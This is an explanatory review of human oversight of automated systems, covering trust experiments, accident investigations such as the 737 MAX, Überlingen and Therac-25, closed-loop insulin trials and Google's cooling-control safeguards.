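Better information also helps people adjust their trust as the machine's condition changes. Some of the volunteers in the juice plant heard continuous sounds linked to the state of the process, while others heard unrelated noise. Those who heard the linked sounds adjusted their trust faster when the automation developed a fault. Computerisation has often removed such cues. Lee and See quote an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable working away from these cues.

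Drivers may regain trust in an automated car quite quickly. Jieun Lee cites an experiment in which trust fell only right after the car prompted the driver to take over, and otherwise kept rising. But a takeover prompt signals that the car has reached a limit. Drivers might, and should, lose more trust in a car that fails without warning.

### Abandoning a better forecaster

Some of the best evidence that people reject good automation comes from forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Participants also lost confidence in the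 model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

The participants were refusing the machine rather than being reasonably cautious, because they had seen the evidence and their choice cost them money. The experiments also complicate the advice to build trust by demonstration, because seeing a machine make errors can lead people to use it less, even when the demonstration shows that it is better.

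The same three researchers reported a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more likely to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts. About as many chose the model when they could change a student's predicted test score by two percentile points as when they could change it by ten. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also predicted more accurately, because they used the model more and could not make its forecasts much worse.

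A plant might copy this by letting operators adjust a computer's set point within a narrow band. The band would limit *g*, the rate of harmful interventions in the model of a human overseer, and encourage operators to keep the controller on. But the designer would have to know which adjustments were safe, because a change of a few degrees in a reactor full of hot sugar could do much more damage than a change of two percentile points in a forecast.

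### Preferring the machine

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion, with people relying more on advice they thought came from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, participants moved an average of 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice, compared with 30% for human advice. At those rates, somebody who guessed 160 pounds and received advice of 180 would have revised the guess to 169 if they believed the advice came from an algorithm, and to 166 if they believed it came from people.

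The preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security experts, who forecast for a living, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

People can also follow a machine that has just failed in front of them. Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit the participants had not used, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it navigate badly. In a small follow-up, some people followed its directions even when it pointed them towards a dark room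 with furniture blocking the doorway.

This is strong evidence against any general reluctance to rely on machines, but weaker evidence of how people would behave in a real fire. Volunteers in a university building may assume that the researchers have kept them safe, and that a robot in the corridor is there for them to follow.

### Why the results differ

Whether people saw errors explains part of the difference. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model's mistakes, while Logg's received advice without finding out how good it was. But it can't explain all of it, because half of Robinette's participants had seen the robot fail and followed it anyway.

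The alternative to the machine probably matters as much. In several of Dietvorst's experiments people could choose their own forecasts, and Logg's participants favoured the algorithm most clearly when the alternative was someone else's judgement. People in the smoke-filled corridor presumably had little confidence in their own knowledge of the building. These results fit well with those from the milk plant, where operators weighed their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. They suggest that much apparent distrust of machines is overconfidence in one's own judgement.

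People's reactions also depend on the kind of task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies that compared reactions to AI and to humans. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task did not require attention to an individual's particular needs. Otherwise, they tended to prefer a person. The preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for software alone. By this account, people should accept a computer that regulates a pump once they believe it does so better than a person, but may resist one that decides a patient's treatment even if they believe it decides better.

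Responsibility for a loss may also affect the choice, but the evidence is indirect. In another pasteurisation experiment that Lee and See describe, volunteers could hand the pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person, though the same controller ran it in both cases. Their decision to delegate depended more on trust when they thought they were delegating to a machine. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when they use a machine. None of these experiments varied only who would suffer from a mistake.

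Finally, taking advice differs from handing over control. A person who gives an algorithm's estimate a weight of 45% appears to appreciate algorithms. But the same person gives their own estimate more weight, so they might well choose their own judgement if they had to pick one, as they must when the only options are manual and automatic control. People with the same opinion of a machine can therefore appear to appreciate it in experiments on advice and refuse it in experiments on control.

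### From forecasts to physical control

The forecasting studies help identify what makes people reject a machine, but they are less useful for estimating how many operators would do so. Even an excellent forecaster is often visibly wrong about something as uncertain as a student's grades. A good industrial controller may run for months without a visible mistake, so its operators would have less reason to develop the aversion that Dietvorst found and more opportunity to become complacent.

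Forecasting also gives people a better chance to correct a mistaken rejection. Someone who ignores a forecast can still check it against the outcome, but an operator who switches off a controller gets no further evidence about it. A brief loss of confidence in a plant's controller could therefore do more lasting harm. Losing money is also a mild penalty, and forecasters usually have time to think. The finding about limited adjustments seems most likely to apply to slow processes, where an operator can change a target and watch the result.

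Even the milk-plant experiments may not apply to every kind of control. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak (2017) points out that process control involves intense monitoring and severe consequences that most consumer automation lacks. In *History and future of human-automation interaction*, Janssen, Donker and colleagues note that untrained people increasingly use automation in settings where mistakes are dangerous, such as cars. They may expect too much or too little of it, and they have had no training to correct those expectations.

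Experienced people rely on machines more than novices do in some studies and less in others. Lee and See cite a comparison in which pilots relied on automation more than students did, apparently because they were used to it, while the students had more confidence in themselves. Yet Logg's security experts discounted algorithms more than lay people did. This may be because the pilots had experience with automation, whereas the security experts had experience with the task. Skilled manual operators new to computer control are more like the security experts, so they may be slow to use a controller that outperforms them.

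## Accident reports on human and automatic safeguards

Accidents can show better than experiments how overseers deal with rare failures, because the people involved have often gone years without seeing one. Official investigators can often establish, to the second, what the computer did and what the overseers could see. But they study few events, most of which ended badly.

### People who corrected a computer

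Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more. The computer processed signals from satellites designed to detect the glow of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need part of that time to choose a response, so Petrov had only a few minutes. He correctly told them that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently produced a signal like that of rocket exhaust.

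Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false: he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't entirely trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The radar was weak evidence, because missiles would not yet have risen above its horizon. The small number of missiles reported was stronger evidence, and Petrov could use it because he knew something about nuclear strategy that wasn't in the computer's program.

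The Soviet Union published no investigation, and the story rests largely on interviews Petrov gave after the Cold War. He said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. He could not launch anything himself, and the officers above him might also have rejected the warning. The case is good evidence that a person can correct a computer using outside knowledge, but weak evidence that Petrov alone prevented a war. He was an engineer who only occasionally worked as duty officer, and he thought a career soldier might have passed the alarm on. If so, *m*, the probability that the overseer fails to catch an error, depended on who was working that night.

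The pilots of Qantas flight 72 had much less chance to prevent harm. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, describes an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008. One of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems. Two minutes later, spikes in the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) caused the flight control computers to pitch the aircraft down as if it were about to stall. The command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. A milder dive followed nearly three minutes later.

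The ATSB found that the other two units were working correctly, so the aircraft had enough correct data to avoid this. The computers also had a filter for false values. When one angle-of-attack reading suddenly differed from the others, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But a second spike just as this period ended could pass through the filter.

The captain pulled back on the stick almost at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first. Simultaneous warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast showed the crew that some of the data were wrong, but they could not tell which computer or sensor was at fault. They levelled off and landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia. The first command came from the same software that keeps pilots inside the flight envelope, and no one could have caught it in time. The pilots were a useful safeguard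 for the rest of the flight.

Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators as saying the accident was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours. One failure in that many hours gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 6 million hours. Airbus could hardly have expected to find such a rare flaw by test flying, and it redesigned the flawed algorithm only after the accident.

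### The single sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a much more dangerous flaw, and its designers relied on pilots to correct it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which worked as follows:

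1. The MAX had larger engines than older 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack they produced extra lift, which tended to push the nose up further.
2. MCAS compensated for this. If the angle of attack was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, it moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.
3. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.
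4. If that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, MCAS moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control column. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS moved the tail again, and it kept doing so for as long as the reading stayed high.
5. Pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down movement of the tail on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. The crew had to cut power to the tail's motor with two other switches and then adjust the tail by turning a wheel.

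Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees and made it depend on a high g-load as well as the angle of attack. It raised the limit and dropped the g-load condition when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had classed a false activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, which allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. That classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. According to a US House committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

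In effect, Boeing had assumed that *m* was close to zero. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's tests had not included the other alarms that a failed angle-of-attack sensor sets off. On the Lion Air flight, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The crew did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should also have appeared, but it did not work on aircraft without an optional display.

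The captain reversed the tail's movement more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off. Its left sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, but the right one was working. A person or program comparing the two readings would have detected a problem.

A different crew had saved the same aircraft from the same fault the evening before. They cut power to the motor after MCAS had activated several times, and flew on to Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit may have helped, since that pilot was free to watch while the others flew. But the crew did not record the shaking column or their use of the switches in the aircraft's log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how serious the fault was.

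By the time of the Ethiopian crash, pilots had received instructions on using the cut-out switches. Flight 302 lasted only six minutes. The crew cut power to the motor, but they had left the engines near take-off thrust, and at that speed the air pressed on the tail so hard that they could not turn the trim wheel. They apparently restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, while the NTSB argued that the investigators should have given more weight to how the crew managed the thrust and the emergency. Even if the NTSB was right, knowing which switches to use did not by itself make the crew a reliable safeguard.

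Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It also activates only once for each high reading and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. These changes reduce *f*, the rate of dangerous failures, and make the pilots' job much easier when one happens.

### Drivers and pilots who had to take over

An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, also depended on someone who got no useful warning. On the night of 18 March 2018 the car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched among classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers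 had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second delay in which the software checked the danger and the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact, while moving at about 40 miles per hour.

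The operator had a television programme playing on a phone and had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing little about their complacency. A few months before the collision, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

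The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the accident for the investigators, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17. This suggests that the simple system already in the car would have been a better safeguard in this accident than the person Uber relied on, although a simulation by the manufacturer is not independent evidence.

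The pilots of Air France flight 447 got a warning when their autopilot switched itself off over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals had blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed sensors for up to about a minute. Because the readings disagreed, the flight control computers changed to a mode without stall protection. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found nothing else seriously wrong with the aircraft. The pilots could still see its pitch and altitude and set its thrust. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a known combination of pitch and thrust until the readings recovered.

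Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft fell into the sea less than four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The warning system made the stall harder to recognise. At very low measured airspeeds, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data as invalid and silenced the warning. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose for a short time, the data became valid and the warning came back.

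The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. This is some evidence for Bainbridge's worry about lost manual skills. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, warns that switching off automation is a harder solution than it may look, because people can take much longer to regain control than designers expect. The Air France pilots had to take over when they had lost both reliable airspeed readings and the protection that would have made their mistake less dangerous.

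### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were heading towards each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Each TCAS computer measures the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them, without using air traffic control radar. If two aircraft get too close, their computers coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

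According to Germany's accident investigators, the controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

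The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had taken the main telephone lines out of service and disabled the visual conflict warning on the radar display. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through by telephone. The controller's instruction to descend would probably have worked if neither aircraft had carried TCAS. It was dangerous because the controller could not see that TCAS had also directed the Boeing to descend.

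The rules did not make clear whether the Tupolev's crew should follow the controller or TCAS. The investigators found that international guidance was incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual gave the controller's instructions priority over TCAS. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS, but this had not yet led to a clear international rule.

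In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. After a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. TCAS instructions therefore override the controller's, but pilots still carry them out. The change makes sense because the TCAS computers have more recent information than the controller and coordinate both aircraft, and there is no time for discussion.

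### An interlock made of software

Sometimes designers remove a safeguard because they think a computer can do its job. The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. Without the target in the way, that beam could kill the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had independent electrical and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer largely relied on software instead.

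Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. The fullest account is a 1993 investigation by the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished the correction within that time, part of the program missed it. The screen then showed the corrected prescription, but the machine was set up incorrectly. Experienced operators were more likely to trigger the fault because they typed faster.

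The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed a key to continue, as staff often did with this machine's frequent error messages, and the patient received a second overdose. The intercom and video link to the treatment room weren't working that day, so the operator could not see or hear the patient trying to get up. No operator could have stopped the first pulse, because it was over in about a second.

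The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At a teaching hospital in Chicago, students' mistakes at the keyboard had blown its fuses but not given anyone an overdose. The physical interlocks had protected patients from the error but had also hidden it. Years of safe use of the Therac-20 were therefore weak evidence that its software was safe without the interlocks. After the Therac-25 accidents, the manufacturer added independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

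### The school in Minab

Militaries often leave the final targeting decision to a person as a safeguard against a computer's mistakes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Associated Press reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that at least one US missile hit the school, which shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible.

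The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Albergotti writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that Maven combines satellite images with other intelligence, can suggest and rank targets, and cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

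Press accounts differ on Maven's role in the Minab strike. Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had built over decades. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. Both accounts could be true if Maven selected the site from the old list. In the same article, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

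The accounts agree more closely about the outdated information. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 using a tool not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared new images with old ones. Common Dreams cites a CNN report that commanders "bypassed warnings" that the database was badly out of date.

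In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that a Pentagon investigation had blamed the strike on both old intelligence and AI-assisted targeting. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The findings reached US Central Command in April, according to KEYT, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. Without them, nobody outside the military can say how much the software's recommendation, the speed of the campaign or the database contributed, or whether different software would have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. That would be true only if somebody had set up the software to run such a search and flag the result.

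### Time, information and authority

| Case | Time to act | Independent information | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | A few minutes | Knowledge of what a first strike would look like | Could report a false alarm |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | About a second per overdose | Almost none at the console | Could stop treatment, but too late |
| Überlingen, 2002 | About 36 seconds | TCAS measurements, separate from radar | Unclear which instruction had priority |
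| Qantas 72, 2008 | Under 2 seconds for the first dive | Contradictory warnings | Computers briefly overrode the pilot |
| Air France 447, 2009 | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | Pitch, thrust and altitude | Full control |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Seconds for each activation, 6 to 12 minutes in all | A second sensor that worked | Could switch off the motor |
| Tempe, 2018 | Up to 5.6 seconds | The view of the road | Full control |
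| Minab, 2026 | Reportedly 24 to 48 hours | A 2019 note outside the target database | Could reportedly remove the target |

The time people had to react explains only some of the outcomes. No person could have reacted fast enough to stop the first Qantas dive or a Therac-25 pulse, so only another machine could have served as the safeguard. But the reviewers in the Minab case reportedly had far more time than Petrov. If they checked the target against the same outdated records that had produced it, neither more time nor another reviewer using those records would have helped.

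Petrov and the Air France pilots both had information from outside the system, but only Petrov knew how to interpret it. The working sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was little use to a crew who didn't know that MCAS was using the faulty one. Independent information has to reach the overseer in a form they can use in the time they have. If the task is only to compare two readings, a computer can do it faster and every time, as Boeing's revised MCAS does.

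It is harder to set a general rule for who should have authority. Überlingen is a reason to give a machine priority over a person in some emergencies, while Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX show why people need a way to overrule a machine that has bad data. The cases differ partly because TCAS receives altitude and distance from both aircraft and coordinates its instructions, whereas MCAS acted on one reading without checking it. Sheridan calls for developers to set out clearly who has authority and responsibility, and Überlingen shows the danger of leaving a crew to work this out in half a minute.

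### Rescues that nobody records

These cases can't show how often people or machines succeed as safeguards, because investigators mostly study accidents. If a pilot notices a fault, corrects it and lands on time, there is usually nothing to investigate. The BEA looked at 13 earlier incidents in which A330s or similar Airbus aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and all of those crews kept control. Few people would have heard of these incidents if flight 447 had not crashed. The Lion Air crew who saved their aircraft are also known because of a later crash.

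*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), compares the study of aviation safety to a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald dealt with in the Second World War. Military planners wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. Wald pointed out that they should put it where those bombers had none, because aircraft hit there had not come back. In aviation, the missing data are the successes. Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, but that figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented. People have used it to argue for removing pilots. Uber, for example, concluded from the role of pilot error in fatal crashes that air taxis should become fully autonomous as soon as possible.

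An official US working group found that 20% of flights have a malfunction that the crew must deal with. The Air Line Pilots Association's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) used this figure to estimate how often pilots intervene. Between 2007 and 2016, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident. If crews dealt with a malfunction on 20% of those flights, they intervened about 126,000 times per accident. If human error contributed to 80% of accidents, there were about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error.

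Most of the malfunctions behind the 157,000 figure were probably minor, and some crews would have landed safely without doing anything about them, so it is not a count of prevented accidents. ALPA is also a union with an interest in keeping pilots in cockpits. But if even one in 10,000 interventions prevented an accident, crews would have prevented about 16 accidents for each one to which human error contributed. However, the comparison is with an aircraft that has today's automation and nobody to deal with its faults. Engineers designing an aircraft to fly without pilots would have to automate many of those interventions, and the union's figure can't show how well they would succeed.

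To get a better record of what crews do, Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and tower controllers and searched flight data for signs that crews had prevented a problem. In one case, a crew reset the selected speed in time to keep the aircraft from flying too fast at 1,000 feet. Interviewees said that people seldom report such actions because they regard them as part of the job. Flight data can show that a crew slowed the aircraft but not why, so the researchers recommended combining the data with observation and pilots' accounts.

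This evidence is hard to interpret. In another study they describe, only 12.4% of more than 10 million arrivals at US airports fully followed the published path and altitudes. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, and others may have been careless or following a controller's instructions. Counting every departure from procedure as an error, or every one as a skilful adjustment, would therefore misrepresent how well people perform. The NASA study shows how to find successful interventions, but it does not estimate how many accidents they prevented.

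Some rescues by machines also go unrecorded. The filter on the A330 presumably rejected many false readings before the one that got through in 2008, and airliners have avoided collisions because their crews followed TCAS. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients, and the only visible sign was a blown fuse. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft is easier to assess because recordings show when the system took over from the pilot.

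## Trials of automated controllers on equipment and patients

In a trial, researchers decide in advance what to measure, let a controller act, and count its successes as well as its failures. Accident investigators, by contrast, start from a failure and work backwards. The best trials also have a comparison group that does the same job without the controller. Some medical trials have such a group, but companies that test controllers on industrial equipment usually compare the results with their own past performance.

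### Insulin with and without a closed loop

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can leave a person unconscious. Many patients wear a pump that delivers insulin under the skin and a sensor that measures glucose continuously. The sensor usually only reports the glucose level, and the patient decides whether to change the dose.

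Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) tested a computer that makes some of those changes. In a 26-week trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to two groups, and everyone completed the trial. The 112 people in the closed-loop group used a system called Control-IQ, which adjusted the steady background flow of insulin and gave extra doses when glucose was too high. The system also had a separate safety module to guard against low glucose. The other 56 people had a sensor and a pump but made the adjustments themselves.

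The closed-loop group's glucose was in the target range (70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre) 71% of the time on average, up from 61% before the trial. The control group stayed at 59%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the benefit was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 14 points. The closed-loop group also spent about 13 fewer minutes a day below the range. Both groups used about the same amount of insulin, so the improvement presumably came from better timing of the insulin.

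The difference was largest at night. Between midnight and 6 a.m., the closed-loop group was in range 76% of the time, compared with 59% for the control group. During the day, the figures were 70% and 59%. The gap was wider at night partly because the program aimed for lower glucose towards morning, but a sleeping patient also can't act on a sensor reading. The trial is strong evidence that these patients did better with the controller than without it. It does not show how much the patients' oversight helped, because no group used the controller without a patient who could step in.

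The trial is also much weaker evidence about rare emergencies. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose so low that it affected consciousness and the person needed help. The closed-loop group went 56 patient-years without a case, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of about one case per 19 patient-years. In the year before the trial, 6 of the group's 112 patients had at least one such episode. At that rate, about three would have had one during the trial, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 5%. The system may therefore have prevented some episodes, but the training that came with the trial may also have helped.

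The closed-loop group reported 17 adverse events and the control group 2. Most of the 17 were episodes of high glucose, almost all caused by failures of the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin from the pump into the body. One led to ketoacidosis. In these cases the computer could command a dose that never reached the patient, much as the vent valve at Louisville stayed shut when the computer commanded it to open. Brown and colleagues suspect that reporting rules were stricter for the experimental pump. This is plausible, because high ketone readings, an early sign of ketoacidosis, occurred on 14 days in the closed-loop group and 15 days in the control group, which was half the size.

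In March 2019 the researchers found a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. They switched off the closed loop for 33 patients, for up to four weeks, until they could send out a correction. No serious harm followed. The patients went back to adjusting their own pumps, which they could do because they had all learned how. This fallback may work less well for someone who starts on automated delivery and rarely has to manage without it.

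The comparison also somewhat favored the closed loop, because the control group's pumps could not suspend insulin when the sensor predicted low glucose, a simpler feature that some pumps now have. That feature might have achieved part of the reduction in low glucose without automating the rest of insulin dosing.

### What the patient still does

Control-IQ is a hybrid closed loop, so the patient still has to tell it about meals. According to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review from July 2026, most commercial systems work this way, and patients often misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal or forget to enter it. Patients also replace infusion sets, answer alarms and manage their own insulin when the loop is off. In the trial, the loop was on for a median of 90% of the time. Patients reported 137 device problems, about one per person every five months, and lost connections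 were the most common.

Patients in both groups had a separate blood glucose meter, which could reveal a faulty sensor. The median closed-loop patient used it about once every five days, and the median control patient about once every three days. This resembles the behavior of operators in the simulated milk plant, who checked automation less when they trusted it. Testing less often may be sensible if the sensor is accurate, but a patient who tests every five days would be unlikely to catch a sensor that goes wrong for one night.

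Later research supports the main result. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found that time in range rose by 11.75 points, almost the same gain as Brown's. The reduction in low glucose during the day was not statistically significant. In type 2 diabetes, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 786 participants and found a larger gain of about 22 points.

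People also keep using these systems outside trials. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) analysed data from 9,451 users and found that automation was on for a median of 94.2% of the time, with no significant change over a year. It included only people with more than a year of data, so it left out anyone who gave up early. Still, it shows that thousands of people will let a computer do a potentially dangerous job for almost the whole day when they can see the result on a screen.

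Professional advice has moved in the same direction. In its 2026 standards of care, the American Diabetes Association dropped certain treatment requirements that patients had to meet before starting automated delivery. Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care* quotes the new wording, which calls automated systems "the preferred insulin delivery system" for everyone with type 1 diabetes. The old requirements were a mild form of prohibition, and some lasted about six years after Brown's trial.

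Researchers are now trying to build controllers that don't need meal announcements. This is difficult because, without an announcement, a controller can respond only once glucose starts to rise, and injected insulin takes time to work. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a trial of a new algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, in 24 adults over three phases of three weeks each. The early results suggest it may meet glucose targets without announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes an open-source system that 16 adolescents used at a camp. Their average time in range was between about 80% and 83% whether or not they announced meals, but each phase lasted only three days and the trial was too small to detect modest differences.

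Fully closed loops may suit type 2 diabetes sooner. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis spent 52.8% of the time with their glucose in range on a fully automated system and 37.7% on conventional treatment. One patient had severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm wasn't running. The protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a larger trial, with 244 participants over 26 weeks.

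### Google's cooling systems

Google first used its data-centre controller as an adviser, rather than comparing it directly with people as Brown's trial did. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that in 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool the servers with less energy. Operators reviewed and carried out each recommendation. They learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the work over more equipment, but complained that following its advice took too much effort. They asked whether it could achieve similar savings without them.

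In the next version, a program in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks trained on past data predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The program chose the combination predicted to use the least energy within the safety limits and sent it to the data centre. Gamble and Gao call this direct control, but a local control system still checked and carried out each action. The program was therefore more like the supervisory computer at Port Arthur than a computer wired straight to a valve.

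Google relied on eight safety mechanisms:

- The program estimated its uncertainty about each possible action and discarded those in which it had low confidence.
- Software checked each chosen action twice, first against limits that the operators had set and then against the local system's own limits.
- The cloud program and the data centre stayed in constant communication.
- Software continuously monitored whether the AI was breaking any safety limit.
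- If it did, the cooling system switched automatically to a neutral state.
- The switch was gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
- Conventional rules could run the cooling whenever the AI was off.
- Operators could override the AI at any time.

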